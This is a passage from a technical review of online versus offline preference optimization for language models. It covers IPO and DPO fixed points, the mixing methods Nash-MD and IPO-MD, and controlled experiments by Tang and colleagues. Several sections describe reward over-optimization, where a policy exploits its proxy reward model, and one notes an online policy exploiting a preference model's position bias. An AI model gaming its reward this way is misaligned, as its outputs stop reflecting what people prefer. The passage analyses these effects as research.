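A response wins half of its comparisons with itself, so the win rates against the dataset policy are

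$$\begin{aligned}
p(A\succ\mu) &= 0.01(0.5)+0.01(0.8)+0.98(0.9)=0.895\\
p(B\succ\mu) &= 0.01(0.2)+0.01(0.5)+0.98(0.9)=0.889\\
p(C\succ\mu) &= 0.01(0.1)+0.01(0.1)+0.98(0.5)=0.492
\end{aligned}$$

A and B look almost equally good because nearly all their comparisons are with C. Dividing by $\tau$, exponentiating and rescaling gives the offline optimum.

One can find the online fixed point by repeating the calculation with the resulting policy in place of $\mu$. The first repetition gives 94.7% A, 4.9% B and 0.4% C, and after two more repetitions the figures barely change.

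| Response | Win rate against dataset | $e^{\text{win rate}/\tau}$ | Offline optimum | Win rate against online policy | $e^{\text{win rate}/\tau}$ | Online fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.895 | 7,708 | 51.0% | 0.5205 | 182.2 | 93.6% |
| B | 0.889 | 7,259 | 48.1% | 0.2250 | 9.5 | 4.9% |
| C | 0.492 | 137 | 0.9% | 0.1059 | 2.9 | 1.5% |

Once the policy has mostly stopped producing C, A and B are compared mainly with each other, and A's advantage becomes obvious. Both final policies beat the dataset policy about 89% of the time, but the online policy beats the offline one 63% of the time. Both calculations use the same preference probabilities, so the online policy improves without any new information about what people prefer.

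The online policy also moves further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 0.83 compared with 0.36 for the offline policy. Lowering $\tau$ to about 0.0024 would let the offline policy move equally far, and its optimum would then be about 92% A. So with perfect knowledge of the win rates, offline IPO could nearly match the online result at the same KL divergence. Tang and colleagues later compared the two at equal KL divergence.

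This would be much harder with a finite dataset. The offline policy would have to detect a difference of 0.6 percentage points between the win rates of A and B, and only one pair in 5,000 would compare them directly. Online sampling makes such comparisons common.

### What happens under Bradley-Terry

The example's preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, if A and B each beat C 90% of the time, they must have the same score, so A should beat B 50% of the time rather than 80%.

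This matters for DPO. Calandriello and colleagues proved that if preferences do follow Bradley-Terry, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO. For each pair, the gradient depends on the difference between the true preference probability and the one implied by the policy. At the RLHF solution this difference is zero for every pair, so it makes no difference how often each pair appears. (The offline solution is unique only if the dataset policy can produce every response.)

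A difference in ideal optima cannot fully explain the online advantage. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, online and offline DPO have the same ideal optimum, so any gap between them would have to come from limited data, incomplete coverage or the path training takes. Real preferences need not follow Bradley-Terry, so different optima may still contribute to the gap for DPO.

IPO's ideal offline and online optima can differ even when preferences fit Bradley-Terry, because its reward is an average win rate, which depends on the opponents. In the example, all three preferences fit Bradley-Terry if A beats C 97.3% of the time. The offline optimum is then about 68% A and 31% B, and the online fixed point is about 94% A and 5% B. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. When preferences follow a sufficiently consistent ranking, changing the sampling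 distribution never reverses the order of IPO's probabilities. Under further conditions, sampling better responses more often widens the gaps between those probabilities.

Tang and colleagues used the same IPO loss online and offline in their main comparison. The ideal objectives still differed, because the sampling distribution determines which responses the model is trained to beat.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

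A fixed point is useful only if training gets near it. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a policy that keeps learning to beat its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) reports that for online IPO, the average of all the policies converges to the equilibrium, while the latest policy cycles around it and may never settle. Averaging is impractical because it would require storing and running every past model.

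The theory is less settled than this suggests. Munos and colleagues cite a proof that the latest policy converges to the regularized equilibrium under an update rule similar to online IPO's, but the speed of convergence depends on the smallest non-zero probability the reference policy gives any response. That probability is tiny for a language model, so the guarantee may have little practical value.

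Chen and colleagues studied what happens when a developer solves IPO completely, samples a new dataset from the result, and repeats. They considered three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. With a fixed uniform reference and only the model's own samples, the policy oscillates if $a/\tau > \sqrt3$. At $\tau = 0.1$, this happens when each response beats the next more than about 67% of the time. If half the samples come from a fixed uniform source, the threshold rises to about 85%.

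When rankings are consistent, the problem is instead that repeated rounds put more and more probability on the top response. Chen and colleagues tested both effects on sets of four responses from a human feedback dataset, 118 with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent ranking. Weaker regularization, or a larger share of the model's own samples, made the oscillations stronger in the sets with cycles and the policies less varied in the consistently ranked sets. These were calculations on preference tables, so they do not show how often a real language model would have either problem.

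### Mixing in the reference policy

Munos and colleagues had already proposed a remedy called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent. The policy learns to beat a mixture of itself and the reference, and its latest version provably converges to the equilibrium. After $T$ steps with a suitable learning rate, the KL divergence between that version and the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for each response, but not neural networks.

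Calandriello and colleagues applied the idea to IPO. Their algorithm, IPO-MD, draws both responses from the geometric mixture

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y) \propto \pi(y)^{1-m}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{m}.$$

Setting $m=0$ gives online IPO, and $m=1$ gives a version that trains against the reference policy. Mixing with the dataset policy $\mu$ instead would let $m$ interpolate continuously between online and offline IPO, but developers rarely have access to $\mu$. IPO-MD is online but off-policy whenever $m>0$.

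Sampling exactly from this mixture is impractical, because rescaling it requires a sum over every possible response. The researchers therefore mix the two models one token at a time. At each position they take a weighted average of the models' log-probabilities for the next token, rescale, and sample. This only approximates the mixture, because the rescaling at each position depends on the tokens chosen so far.

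IPO-MD has the same fixed point as Nash-MD-PG, the version of Nash-MD for neural networks, if both use the same $m$ and $\tau$. Nash-MD-PG updates the probability of one response, sampled from the policy, while IPO-MD updates the probabilities of two responses, both sampled from the mixture. At the shared fixed point, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with slightly stronger regularization, $\tau/(1-m)$ instead of $\tau$.

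An earlier summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues helps separate the effect of the opponent from that of on-policy sampling. They always sampled the response being updated from the current policy, but varied the policy that generated the opposing response. PaLM 2 Large preferred the model trained by self-play to the one trained against the fixed SFT model 78.9% of the time. The model trained against a mixture with $m=0.125$ beat the self-play model 59.2% of the time.

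A fixed opponent can limit how much a policy improves, even when the policy is trained on fresh samples of its own. The model trained to beat the SFT model did so 94.3% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the self-play model. The model trained against the fixed opponent may have stayed closer to the reference, or it may have learned more slowly because a policy that already wins nearly every comparison gets little useful feedback. The researchers did not tune the settings heavily and presented the experiment as an illustration rather than a contest.

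### The summarization experiments

Calandriello and colleagues compared six online methods on summarization. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5X model that they had already fine-tuned to write summaries. The preference model and the reward model for the reinforcement learning (RL) baseline each had 3 billion parameters and learned from 92,820 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They then trained the policies on news articles from a different dataset, XSum, for up to 30,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step.

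The researchers chose each method's settings and best checkpoint by its win rate against a fixed RL model. They then ran each method with three random seeds and compared every pair of runs on 2,000 prompts, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Each figure is the average win rate of the method on the left:

| Method | vs IPO-MD | vs DPO | vs SLiC | vs Nash-MD-PG | vs RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 51.5% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
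| IPO-MD | – | 60.0% | 59.4% | 60.8% | 77.8% |
| Online DPO | 40.0% | – | 49.3% | 52.0% | 72.7% |

The standard deviations across seeds were between 0.4 and 4.1 percentage points, so online IPO and IPO-MD were effectively tied and both clearly beat the rest. Mixing in the reference did not measurably improve results. SLiC's best regularization value was the largest one tested, so a wider search might have improved it. The RL model was also at a disadvantage because the researchers chose it after 10,000 steps and then selected the other methods by how well they beat it.

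Online IPO probably did not win by reaching its theoretical equilibrium. Its best setting was $\tau = 1$, and because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the fixed-point formula can then raise one response's probability relative to another's by a factor of at most $e \approx 2.7$. Even if the judge ranked all responses perfectly consistently, such a policy would beat the SFT model only about 58% of the time. The online IPO policy beat a tuned RL model 79% of the time, so it had almost certainly changed much more, either because the training code scaled the probabilities differently or because the run ended far from the fixed point.

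In an appendix, online DPO and online IPO significantly outperformed their offline versions across a range of regularization strengths. Calandriello and colleagues warn that the setting strongly favoured online training because the initial model could already write good summaries. Online training also used news articles like those in the evaluation, whereas the human preference pairs were about Reddit posts. The model that labelled the new summaries was about four times as large as the policy.

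A later test supports part of the ranking. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety-related prompts. Their version of online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG in 61–62% of comparisons, almost the same margin as on summarization. But it won only about 39% against their version of Nash-MD with an IPO-style loss, and about 34% against EGPO, which computes a lookahead step before each update to avoid cycling. The model that judged the comparisons also supplied the training labels, so these win rates measure how well each method optimized its feedback, not whether people would prefer the results.

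## The controlled comparison of online and offline training

In their May 2024 study of the performance gap, Tang and colleagues used one model to give online feedback and another to judge the results. A large preference model stood in for human judgement, and a smaller one, trained on the large model's labels, gave the feedback. Offline training used the large model's labels directly. The researchers took this design from earlier work at OpenAI, along with the idea of comparing policies by how far each had moved from its starting point.

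### Over-optimization and the KL budget

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a developer can optimize a policy against a learned reward model before the true quality of its responses falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the measure of true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

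The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. This is over-optimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps, and a policy trained against it will write answers that are far too long.

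Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the policy from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy. It peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their peaks came later and were higher.

On this view, KL divergence is a budget that measures how far a policy has moved from the SFT model, not how much computing time or how many labels it used. Every policy has to move away from the SFT model to improve, and a more efficient method gains more quality for the same movement.

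Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since worked out how the useful budget depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, moving further cannot help. Data have sharply diminishing returns too: going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 12%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

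The upper limit applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, with or without a proxy. In this model, online and offline training on the same dataset therefore have the same upper limit, and a gap between them can only come from how close each gets to it. The model simplifies heavily by treating the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real preference models are useful because they do generalize.

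### From one dataset to two policies

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and Chat Arena, a collection of side-by-side comparisons of chatbot answers. All the models came from Google's T5X family. They followed the same procedure for each dataset.

1. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter golden preference model on the original preference labels.
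2. The golden model relabelled the pairs in the dataset. From then on, its preferences counted as the truth.
3. For offline training, a 770-million-parameter policy learned from the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss.
4. For online training, a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters, first learned from the same relabelled pairs. An identical copy of the starting policy then wrote two new responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the winner, and the policy took a step on the IPO loss.
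5. The golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline policy.

Online and offline training used the same prompts, starting policy and loss, but differed in where the responses came from. The offline policy also had better labels, because they came directly from the golden model, while the online policy's labels came from a much smaller model trained on the golden model's labels.

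Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the starting policy on all four datasets pooled and, unusually, on both responses in every pair, including the losing ones. They wanted only to make sure that it could write reasonable responses like those in the data, not to make it good. This removes most of the initial shift that Guo and colleagues described, so any gap is harder to attribute to a dataset written by a very different model.

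The preference models needed a correction for order. Even after training on randomly ordered pairs, they still somewhat favoured one position. The online policy easily learned to exploit this. The researchers therefore ran the model on both orders and used only the sign of the difference,

$$r(x,y_1,y_2) - r(x,y_2,y_1),$$

to choose the winner. This rule gives the same answer every time, so the relabelled data contain none of the disagreement found among human annotators.

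Tang and colleagues trained the baseline policy with online IPO, using labels from the golden model. A policy with a 50% win rate against this baseline therefore does as well as one trained directly on the golden model's labels, and a rate well below 50% does not necessarily mean that training failed.

To estimate the KL divergence, the researchers sampled one response to each of 256 training prompts. At every position in a response, they computed the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. They then summed these values over each response and averaged the sums over the prompts. This method should be less noisy than comparing only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, because it uses the whole distribution at each position.

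### One setting online, many offline

Every online run in the main comparison used the default settings of 4,000 gradient steps, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, $\beta = 0.1$ and 32 pairs per step. For offline training, Tang and colleagues also varied the learning rate ($3\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$), $\beta$ (0.1, 0.5 and 1) and the number of steps (4,000 and 20,000), which allows up to 18 combinations. They pooled the checkpoints from these runs to find the best offline performance at each level of KL divergence.

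This mostly favours offline training, which had more chances to find a good setting. Picking the best of many noisy measurements also inflates its result. The longest offline runs took five times as many steps as the online ones and processed 640,000 pairs. If the summarization dataset was the one Calandriello and colleagues used, which has 92,820 comparisons, those runs went through it nearly seven times.

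Tang and colleagues partly adapted their default settings from earlier work that had tuned them extensively for summarization. Calandriello and colleagues, for instance, had tried five regularization strengths for online IPO. But the defaults differed from the earlier settings. The earlier experiments used a learning rate ten times as high, and online IPO did best in them with a regularization strength of 1. Tang and colleagues did no tuning for the other three tasks, even though they noticed that harmlessness needed fewer steps.

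Testing more settings for online training might not have changed the results much. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty in reinforcement learning acted like early stopping, leaving the policy at an earlier point on the same curve. They warned that this finding could be sensitive to other settings, and it may not carry over to IPO.

### Online training peaked higher on all four tasks

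Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence, with one point for each checkpoint. Both online and offline policies improved at first and then got worse. At the same KL divergence, the online policies were generally better, and their best win rate was higher on every task. The difference in best win rate was larger on summarization and helpfulness than on Chat Arena and harmlessness.

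The prior tuning on summarization cannot explain this pattern, because helpfulness also had one of the larger gaps without any tuning of its own.

Tang and colleagues call the gap statistically significant across the four datasets combined, but they do not name a test. With 2,048 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, so a plot with many points contains less independent evidence than it seems to. These uncertainties matter most for Chat Arena and harmlessness, where the online and offline peaks were closer together.

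The peaks are firmer evidence than the comparison at equal KL divergence. Gao and colleagues had warned against using KL divergence to compare how much different algorithms optimize. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, where a model writes $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses produces only about 6 units of KL divergence, and reinforcement learning needed far more for a similar gain. Changes to a policy can increase KL divergence without improving quality, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. One of the researchers explained under a LessWrong post about *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they had used KL mostly because earlier work did.

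The warning applies less strongly to Tang and colleagues, who compared two uses of the same loss. Still, if offline training moves the policy in more directions that do not affect quality, it will look worse at equal KL divergence without having been "optimized" any harder. This problem does not affect the finding that the online peaks were higher, because the height of a peak does not depend on what the horizontal axis measures.

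### Why offline training might waste its budget

Later work offers an explanation for the inefficiency. In IPO, the squared term $h^2$ in the loss acts as a KL penalty when both responses are sampled from the current policy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that on a fixed dataset, the same term approximates a KL penalty only near the starting policy. The term restrains the policy on the dataset's responses, but as the policy drifts, it can push probability towards responses outside the dataset, which have no labels.

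They illustrated this with a problem with only four possible responses. Under strong regularization, the gradient of the squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the true KL penalty. As the regularization weakened, the two directions diverged and could even become opposed.

Their remedy keeps the old dataset but gives each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

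with a limit on extreme values. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more. If the reference policy wrote the dataset, the unclipped weights make the average offline loss equal to the online one. In their experiments this reduced over-optimization, especially under weak regularization. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the weights change the whole loss, including the part that teaches the policy which response won.

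Other experiments confirm that offline methods over-optimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven regularization strengths. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own on a separate set of evaluation prompts. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under weak regularization, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data, so win rates can decline without repeated training on the same pairs.

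IPO over-optimized the least of the three losses, and at 6.9 billion parameters it did so little or not at all. The decline that Tang and colleagues saw with offline IPO may therefore be milder in larger models. Rafailov and colleagues did not train any online models, so their results are not direct evidence about the gap between online and offline training.

### Two misprints

Two formulas in the performance-gap study conflict with its own definitions. The version of the IPO loss in an appendix confirms that the printed target of $\beta/2$, noted earlier as a likely mistake, should be $1/(2\beta)$, as in the original loss of Azar and colleagues. At $\beta = 0.1$, the correct target is 5, so the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the winner's probability relative to the loser's by about 148. With the printed target of 0.05, the factor would be about 1.05, and the policy would hardly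 change.

The study also misprints the ratio inside the KL divergence as $\pi_{\text{sft}}/\pi_\theta$ instead of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{sft}}$, which would make the divergence negative. The misprint probably didn't affect the plots, because the estimation procedure adds up ordinary divergences between next-token distributions, which are never negative.

### Limits of the comparison

The models were small even for 2024, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger ones might have changed the conclusions somewhat. They also trained and evaluated only on prompts from the datasets' training splits, so the experiment does not show whether online training helps more or less on unfamiliar prompts.

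The experiment depends on a synthetic judge, since no one could pay people to compare every checkpoint on 2,048 prompts. But this judge, the golden model, is itself a T5X preference model that reads two responses together. The proxy, a smaller model of the same design, may learn its preferences unusually easily, perhaps more easily than it would learn those of real people. The offline policy has to represent the same preferences through the probabilities of whole responses, which is a different task. Tang and colleagues concede that their controlled setting might distort how complex reward modelling is, and Gao and colleagues had raised a similar worry about correlations between reward models. If the proxy was unrealistically good, the experiment overstates the advantage of online training.

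The measured gap could also depend on the baseline if the golden model's preferences do not form a consistent ranking. Offline IPO trains a policy to beat the responses in the dataset, but the evaluation measures how often that policy beats a strong baseline trained online.

Tang and colleagues did not match the amount of computation, which is higher for online training. In similar experiments, Calandriello and colleagues used 16 chips for online runs and 8 for offline runs. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time might therefore see a smaller advantage from online training than these plots show. However, the sweep included much longer offline runs, which makes it less likely that extra steps alone would close the gap.

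*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), a study of protein structure prediction, gave online and offline DPO the same number of calls to a scoring oracle. It reports almost no difference between them at 100 calls. At 1,000 calls, online DPO averaged 0.708 on a measure of structural similarity, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every call limit. These averages come from five runs on one protein. The online runs could use their calls to score new candidates as the model improved, whereas in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the golden model never labelled the online policy's training samples.

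The study compared two versions of IPO. It did not test PPO, which has no obvious offline version and would have added the difficulty of training a value network. Tang and colleagues expected the results to carry over to DPO, which had shown a similar trade-off between KL divergence and performance in their earlier work. They also expected at least some of the insights to apply to other RLHF algorithms.

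### Five possible explanations

Tang and colleagues then proposed five explanations that they could test:

1. Online training covers a more diverse set of responses, because the policy that writes them keeps changing.
2. Offline training suffers because mediocre policies wrote the dataset, and better responses would fix the problem.
3. The proxy preference model is better than the offline policy at telling which response is preferred, and a policy that improved at this would also write better responses.
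4. The problem lies in contrastive losses, which try to raise one response relative to another, rather than in the offline data.
5. The gap appears because the policies are small, and larger ones would close it.

Their experiments suggested that none of these fully explains the gap, although coverage seemed to matter more with a different loss and with larger policies. They did not mean the list to be exhaustive, and it omits, for example, the difference between the offline and online IPO objectives that Calandriello and colleagues had described two months earlier.

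## Tests of data coverage, response quality and closeness to the model

Tang and colleagues tested their first two explanations, coverage and response quality, by changing the offline dataset while keeping the IPO loss, the starting policy and the golden judge the same.

### Replaying an online run

An online run of 4,000 steps, with 32 pairs per step, produces 128,000 pairs. Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs in the order the policy generated them, each with its prompt and the proxy preference model's label.

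Offline training on these pairs in their original order should reproduce the online run. Both runs start from the same SFT model with the same settings, and the online update treats each pair as fixed data, regardless of when the policy generated it. The first update is therefore identical in both runs, and so is each one after it.

Confirming this in practice took care, because the learning curves diverged drastically if the same text was split into different tokens or if an interruption on the computing cluster lost one or two batches. Once the researchers fixed these problems, the training statistics agreed to within about 0.1%. The discrepancy grew slowly and could be visible in the loss by the end, but the final policies performed about equally well. Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining discrepancy to the hardware, on which the same calculation can give very slightly different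 results each time.

A policy trained on a fixed dataset can therefore be as good as one trained online, at least if the pairs arrive in exactly the right order.

### The same pairs in random order

The researchers then shuffled the saved pairs and trained offline on them with several learning rates and values of $\beta$. Although the shuffled data contained the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, training on it worked little better overall than ordinary offline training and remained clearly worse than online training.

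Chat Arena was a partial exception. Training on shuffled data came much closer to online training there, and Tang and colleagues accept that the order of the data may matter less on this task once the coverage is right. The gap between online and offline training was also smaller on Chat Arena to begin with.

The policy trained on shuffled data can be compared more cleanly with the online policy than with the ordinary offline policy. It learned from the same labels as the online policy, so labels cannot explain the difference between those two. Ordinary offline training used the golden model's labels, which were more accurate than the proxy's labels on the shuffled pairs. Wider coverage may have helped while the worse labels did harm, so the small net improvement is weak evidence that coverage has no value.

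Tang and colleagues also varied the amount of shuffling. A little shuffling kept the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate close to that of online training, but with enough shuffling, win rates at a given KL divergence fell. In a complete shuffle of 4,000 steps, the average pair moves about 1,300 steps from its original position, and half of the pairs reach the new policy at an earlier step than the one at which they appeared in the online run. The training data apparently need to come from about the same stage of training as the policy, though an exact match isn't necessary.

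Shuffling doesn't change the average loss over the whole dataset. If only one policy minimized this average and training always found it, the order of the data wouldn't affect the result. The gap between the replayed and shuffled runs must therefore come from the path that training takes, and a theory that describes only the minimum of the loss cannot explain it.

### The tandem effect

The experiment builds on *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney trained two agents side by side on Atari games. The active agent chose the moves and generated the data. The passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order, but its network started from different random weights. The passive agent generally failed to learn, even though the same data was sufficient for the active one. The researchers called this the tandem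 effect, after the bicycle on which only the front rider steers.

Their explanation is that the active agent seldom tries moves it rates as bad, so the data contain few examples of them. The passive agent's network may overrate one of these moves by accident. An active agent that overrated the same move would try it, score badly and correct the rating. The passive agent gets no such correction during training, so it makes the mistake when the researchers test it. On average across 57 games, the two agents preferred different moves in more than 75% of the situations in the data.

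The passive agent can fail even if it starts with the same weights as the active one. In a second version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on games that the original played. The copy's data came from a policy identical to its own starting point, but its play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. This resembles the gradual shift in offline preference training on pairs sampled from the SFT model.

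The tandem effect shrank substantially when 10–20% of a passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did.

Tang and colleagues call their shuffled data the tandem dataset, but their experiment differs from the Atari experiment. The passive Atari agent got the data in the original order and failed because it was a different learner from the one that produced them. The policy trained on shuffled data had the same starting weights as the online policy and fell short because the order was different. The replayed run, the only one to keep both the starting weights and the order, was also the only one to match online training. A natural reading is that data help most when they match the learner's current behaviour, and that changing either the learner or the order breaks this match.

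Results from robotics and simple games support this reading. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside it. Across 31 tasks, it compared an active agent with two passive ones that had different starting weights. One received the active agent's batches in their original order, and the other drew at random from all the data the active agent had collected. Both passive agents generally performed worse than the active one, and the one that received the batches in order was often the worse of the two. Preserving the order evidently does not help much when a different agent is learning from the data.

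Game-playing agents are an imperfect parallel for language models. A game consists of many moves, so one error can lead to unfamiliar situations and further errors. Many game-playing agents also train on their own estimates of future scores, a technique called bootstrapping that can magnify mistakes. IPO compares complete responses and doesn't bootstrap. But Ostrovski and colleagues found that the tandem effect also appeared without bootstrapping, which only amplified it, so a related problem in preference training is not surprising.

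### What the shuffling test rules out

The test shows that, with the IPO loss and a policy of 770 million parameters, training offline on the same responses is not enough to match online training, though the result is less clear for Chat Arena than for the other tasks. Coverage may still matter, since a dataset may do badly because it lacks useful responses. Shuffled data came closer to matching online training with another loss and with larger policies.

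The test also does not establish why order matters. Shuffling both breaks the match between the pairs and the current policy and changes when the policy trains on weak responses. The weakest responses come first in an online run, but shuffling spreads them evenly, so about a quarter of the pairs in the last quarter of training come from the first quarter of the online run. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from such pairs late in training might be counterproductive.

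Varying the amount of shuffling cannot separate these two explanations, because heavier shuffling increases both problems. A true tandem experiment could. The researchers would give the saved pairs, in their original order, to a policy that had gone through a separate round of supervised fine-tuning. The responses would still improve from start to finish, but they would no longer be the learner's own. Tang and colleagues did not report such a run. (The drastic divergence after a lost batch hints at what might happen, but learning curves can diverge without the final policy being any worse.)

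Even where shuffled data work well, a developer can only obtain them by completing an online run, which already produces a policy that is roughly as good or better.

### Training only on strong responses

To test whether weak responses explain the performance gap, Tang and colleagues took the final policy from online training, which had a very high win rate, and used it to generate two new responses to each prompt in the original dataset. The golden model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the SFT model offline on this data for 20,000 steps, with several learning rates.

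Every response in the dataset came from a strong policy and every label came from the best available judge, but the resulting policies were only slightly better than the SFT model. Their win rates stayed low even as their KL divergence grew.

The IPO objective of Azar and colleagues rewards a policy for beating the dataset policy $\mu$, so Tang and colleagues describe the ideal offline policy as an improvement on $\mu$. The trained policies were far worse than $\mu$, which is hard to reconcile with that objective.

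Their description is slightly too strong. The objective's KL term penalizes divergence from the SFT model, not from $\mu$. If $\mu$ is far from the SFT model, the policy that maximizes the objective may stay closer to the SFT model and lose to $\mu$ more often than it wins.

The conflict remains, however, in a different form. A policy that maximizes this objective must have the highest win rate against $\mu$ of any policy with the same KL divergence or less. Otherwise, switching to the better policy would raise the win rate without raising the penalty. Tang and colleagues' own online policies did much better at similar KL divergences, so the offline runs cannot have ended near the theoretical optimum. (Strictly, the plots show win rates against the fixed baseline and not against $\mu$, but both are strong policies trained with online IPO.)

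The theory even predicts that offline training will recover $\mu$ exactly if the fixed-point policy of online IPO generates the dataset and $\beta$ is the same. The offline optimum and the online fixed point can then differ only in the opponent, which is the same for both. The online policy had probably not reached its fixed point after 4,000 steps, so there is no reason to expect an exact match, but a policy barely better than the SFT model is still far from a match.

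### How missing support could explain the failure

Tang and colleagues question the theory's assumption that $\mu$ has full support, meaning that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data. A language model technically meets this condition, since it assigns every sequence of tokens a probability above zero. But a real dataset has only a few responses per prompt, and a strong policy may practically never write the kind of response that a weak one usually writes.

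Suppose, for example, that a prompt has two good responses, A and B, and one bad response, C. The judge always prefers A to B and both to C. The SFT model writes C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each. The strong policy $\mu$ writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C, so the dataset contains only comparisons of A with B.

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO tries to make training multiply A's probability relative to B's by about 148. All three of these policies do so, and all three have a loss of zero:

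| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still mostly bad | 9.93% | 0.07% | 90% |
| Good | 98.3% | 0.7% | 1% |
| Worse than the SFT model | 0.099% | 0.001% | 99.9% |

The formula for the offline optimum yields the good policy because it assumes that C appears in the data, however rarely, and loses every time. The actual dataset does not contain C, so the loss does not favor the good policy over the others. An online run would start by generating C repeatedly, and the proxy would label C the loser whenever it was compared with A or B.

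The failed prediction therefore does not contradict the uniqueness theorem of Azar and colleagues, which requires $\mu$ and the reference policy to cover the same responses.

DPO can change the probability of a response outside its dataset, although Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) present a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a DPO update leaves it unchanged. The theorem cannot hold in general. Probabilities must add up to one, so changing those of the preferred and rejected responses usually affects the rest, and in a neural network the same parameters determine them all. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) describes a test with eight prompts and eight responses in which DPO raised the probability of a response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The theorem is correct that such a response gets no direct signal from the data, so its probability can rise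 or fall.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes another part of that work and proves that an uncovered response keeps a probability of zero if the reference policy gives it zero. This result offers little protection in practice, because language models don't assign probabilities of exactly zero.

The SFT model may also give the strong responses little or no probability. *P²-DPO* (2026) argues that DPO cannot learn a preferred response that the reference policy would never produce. With real models, this limit is a matter of degree. If the SFT model gives a response a probability of one in a billion, multiplying it by 148 still leaves it below one in six million. Training on a strong policy's responses can therefore help only if the model generalizes from them to responses it is likely to write.

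Good responses can still be useful data. In theoretical work on how sampling shapes IPO, Chen and colleagues proved that if one response beats every other, some sampling distribution always makes IPO give it the highest probability. The distributions in their proof favour the better responses, but the proof also assumes that every response appears in the data. A dataset written entirely by a strong policy does not meet that assumption.

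### Pairs close to the starting model

Tang and colleagues next built datasets that varied in how close the responses were to the SFT model, how much the two responses in a pair differed, and how good the responses were. They used the SFT model and two checkpoints of the online policy, from steps 800 and 4,000. The golden model labelled all the pairs.

The original dataset was a fourth case. Supervised fine-tuning had used both responses from every pair, so the SFT model generated text much like the dataset's. The researchers therefore treated the dataset as roughly equivalent to pairs in which the SFT model had generated both responses.

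| Who wrote the two responses | Sides close to the SFT model | Contrast between sides | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset (roughly SFT and SFT) | Both | Small | Hard to beat |
| SFT and step 800 | One | Large | Similar to the original dataset; the better one varied by task |
| Step 800 and step 4,000 | Neither | Large | Clearly worse than SFT and step 800 |
| Step 4,000 and step 4,000 | Neither | Small | Barely better than the SFT model |

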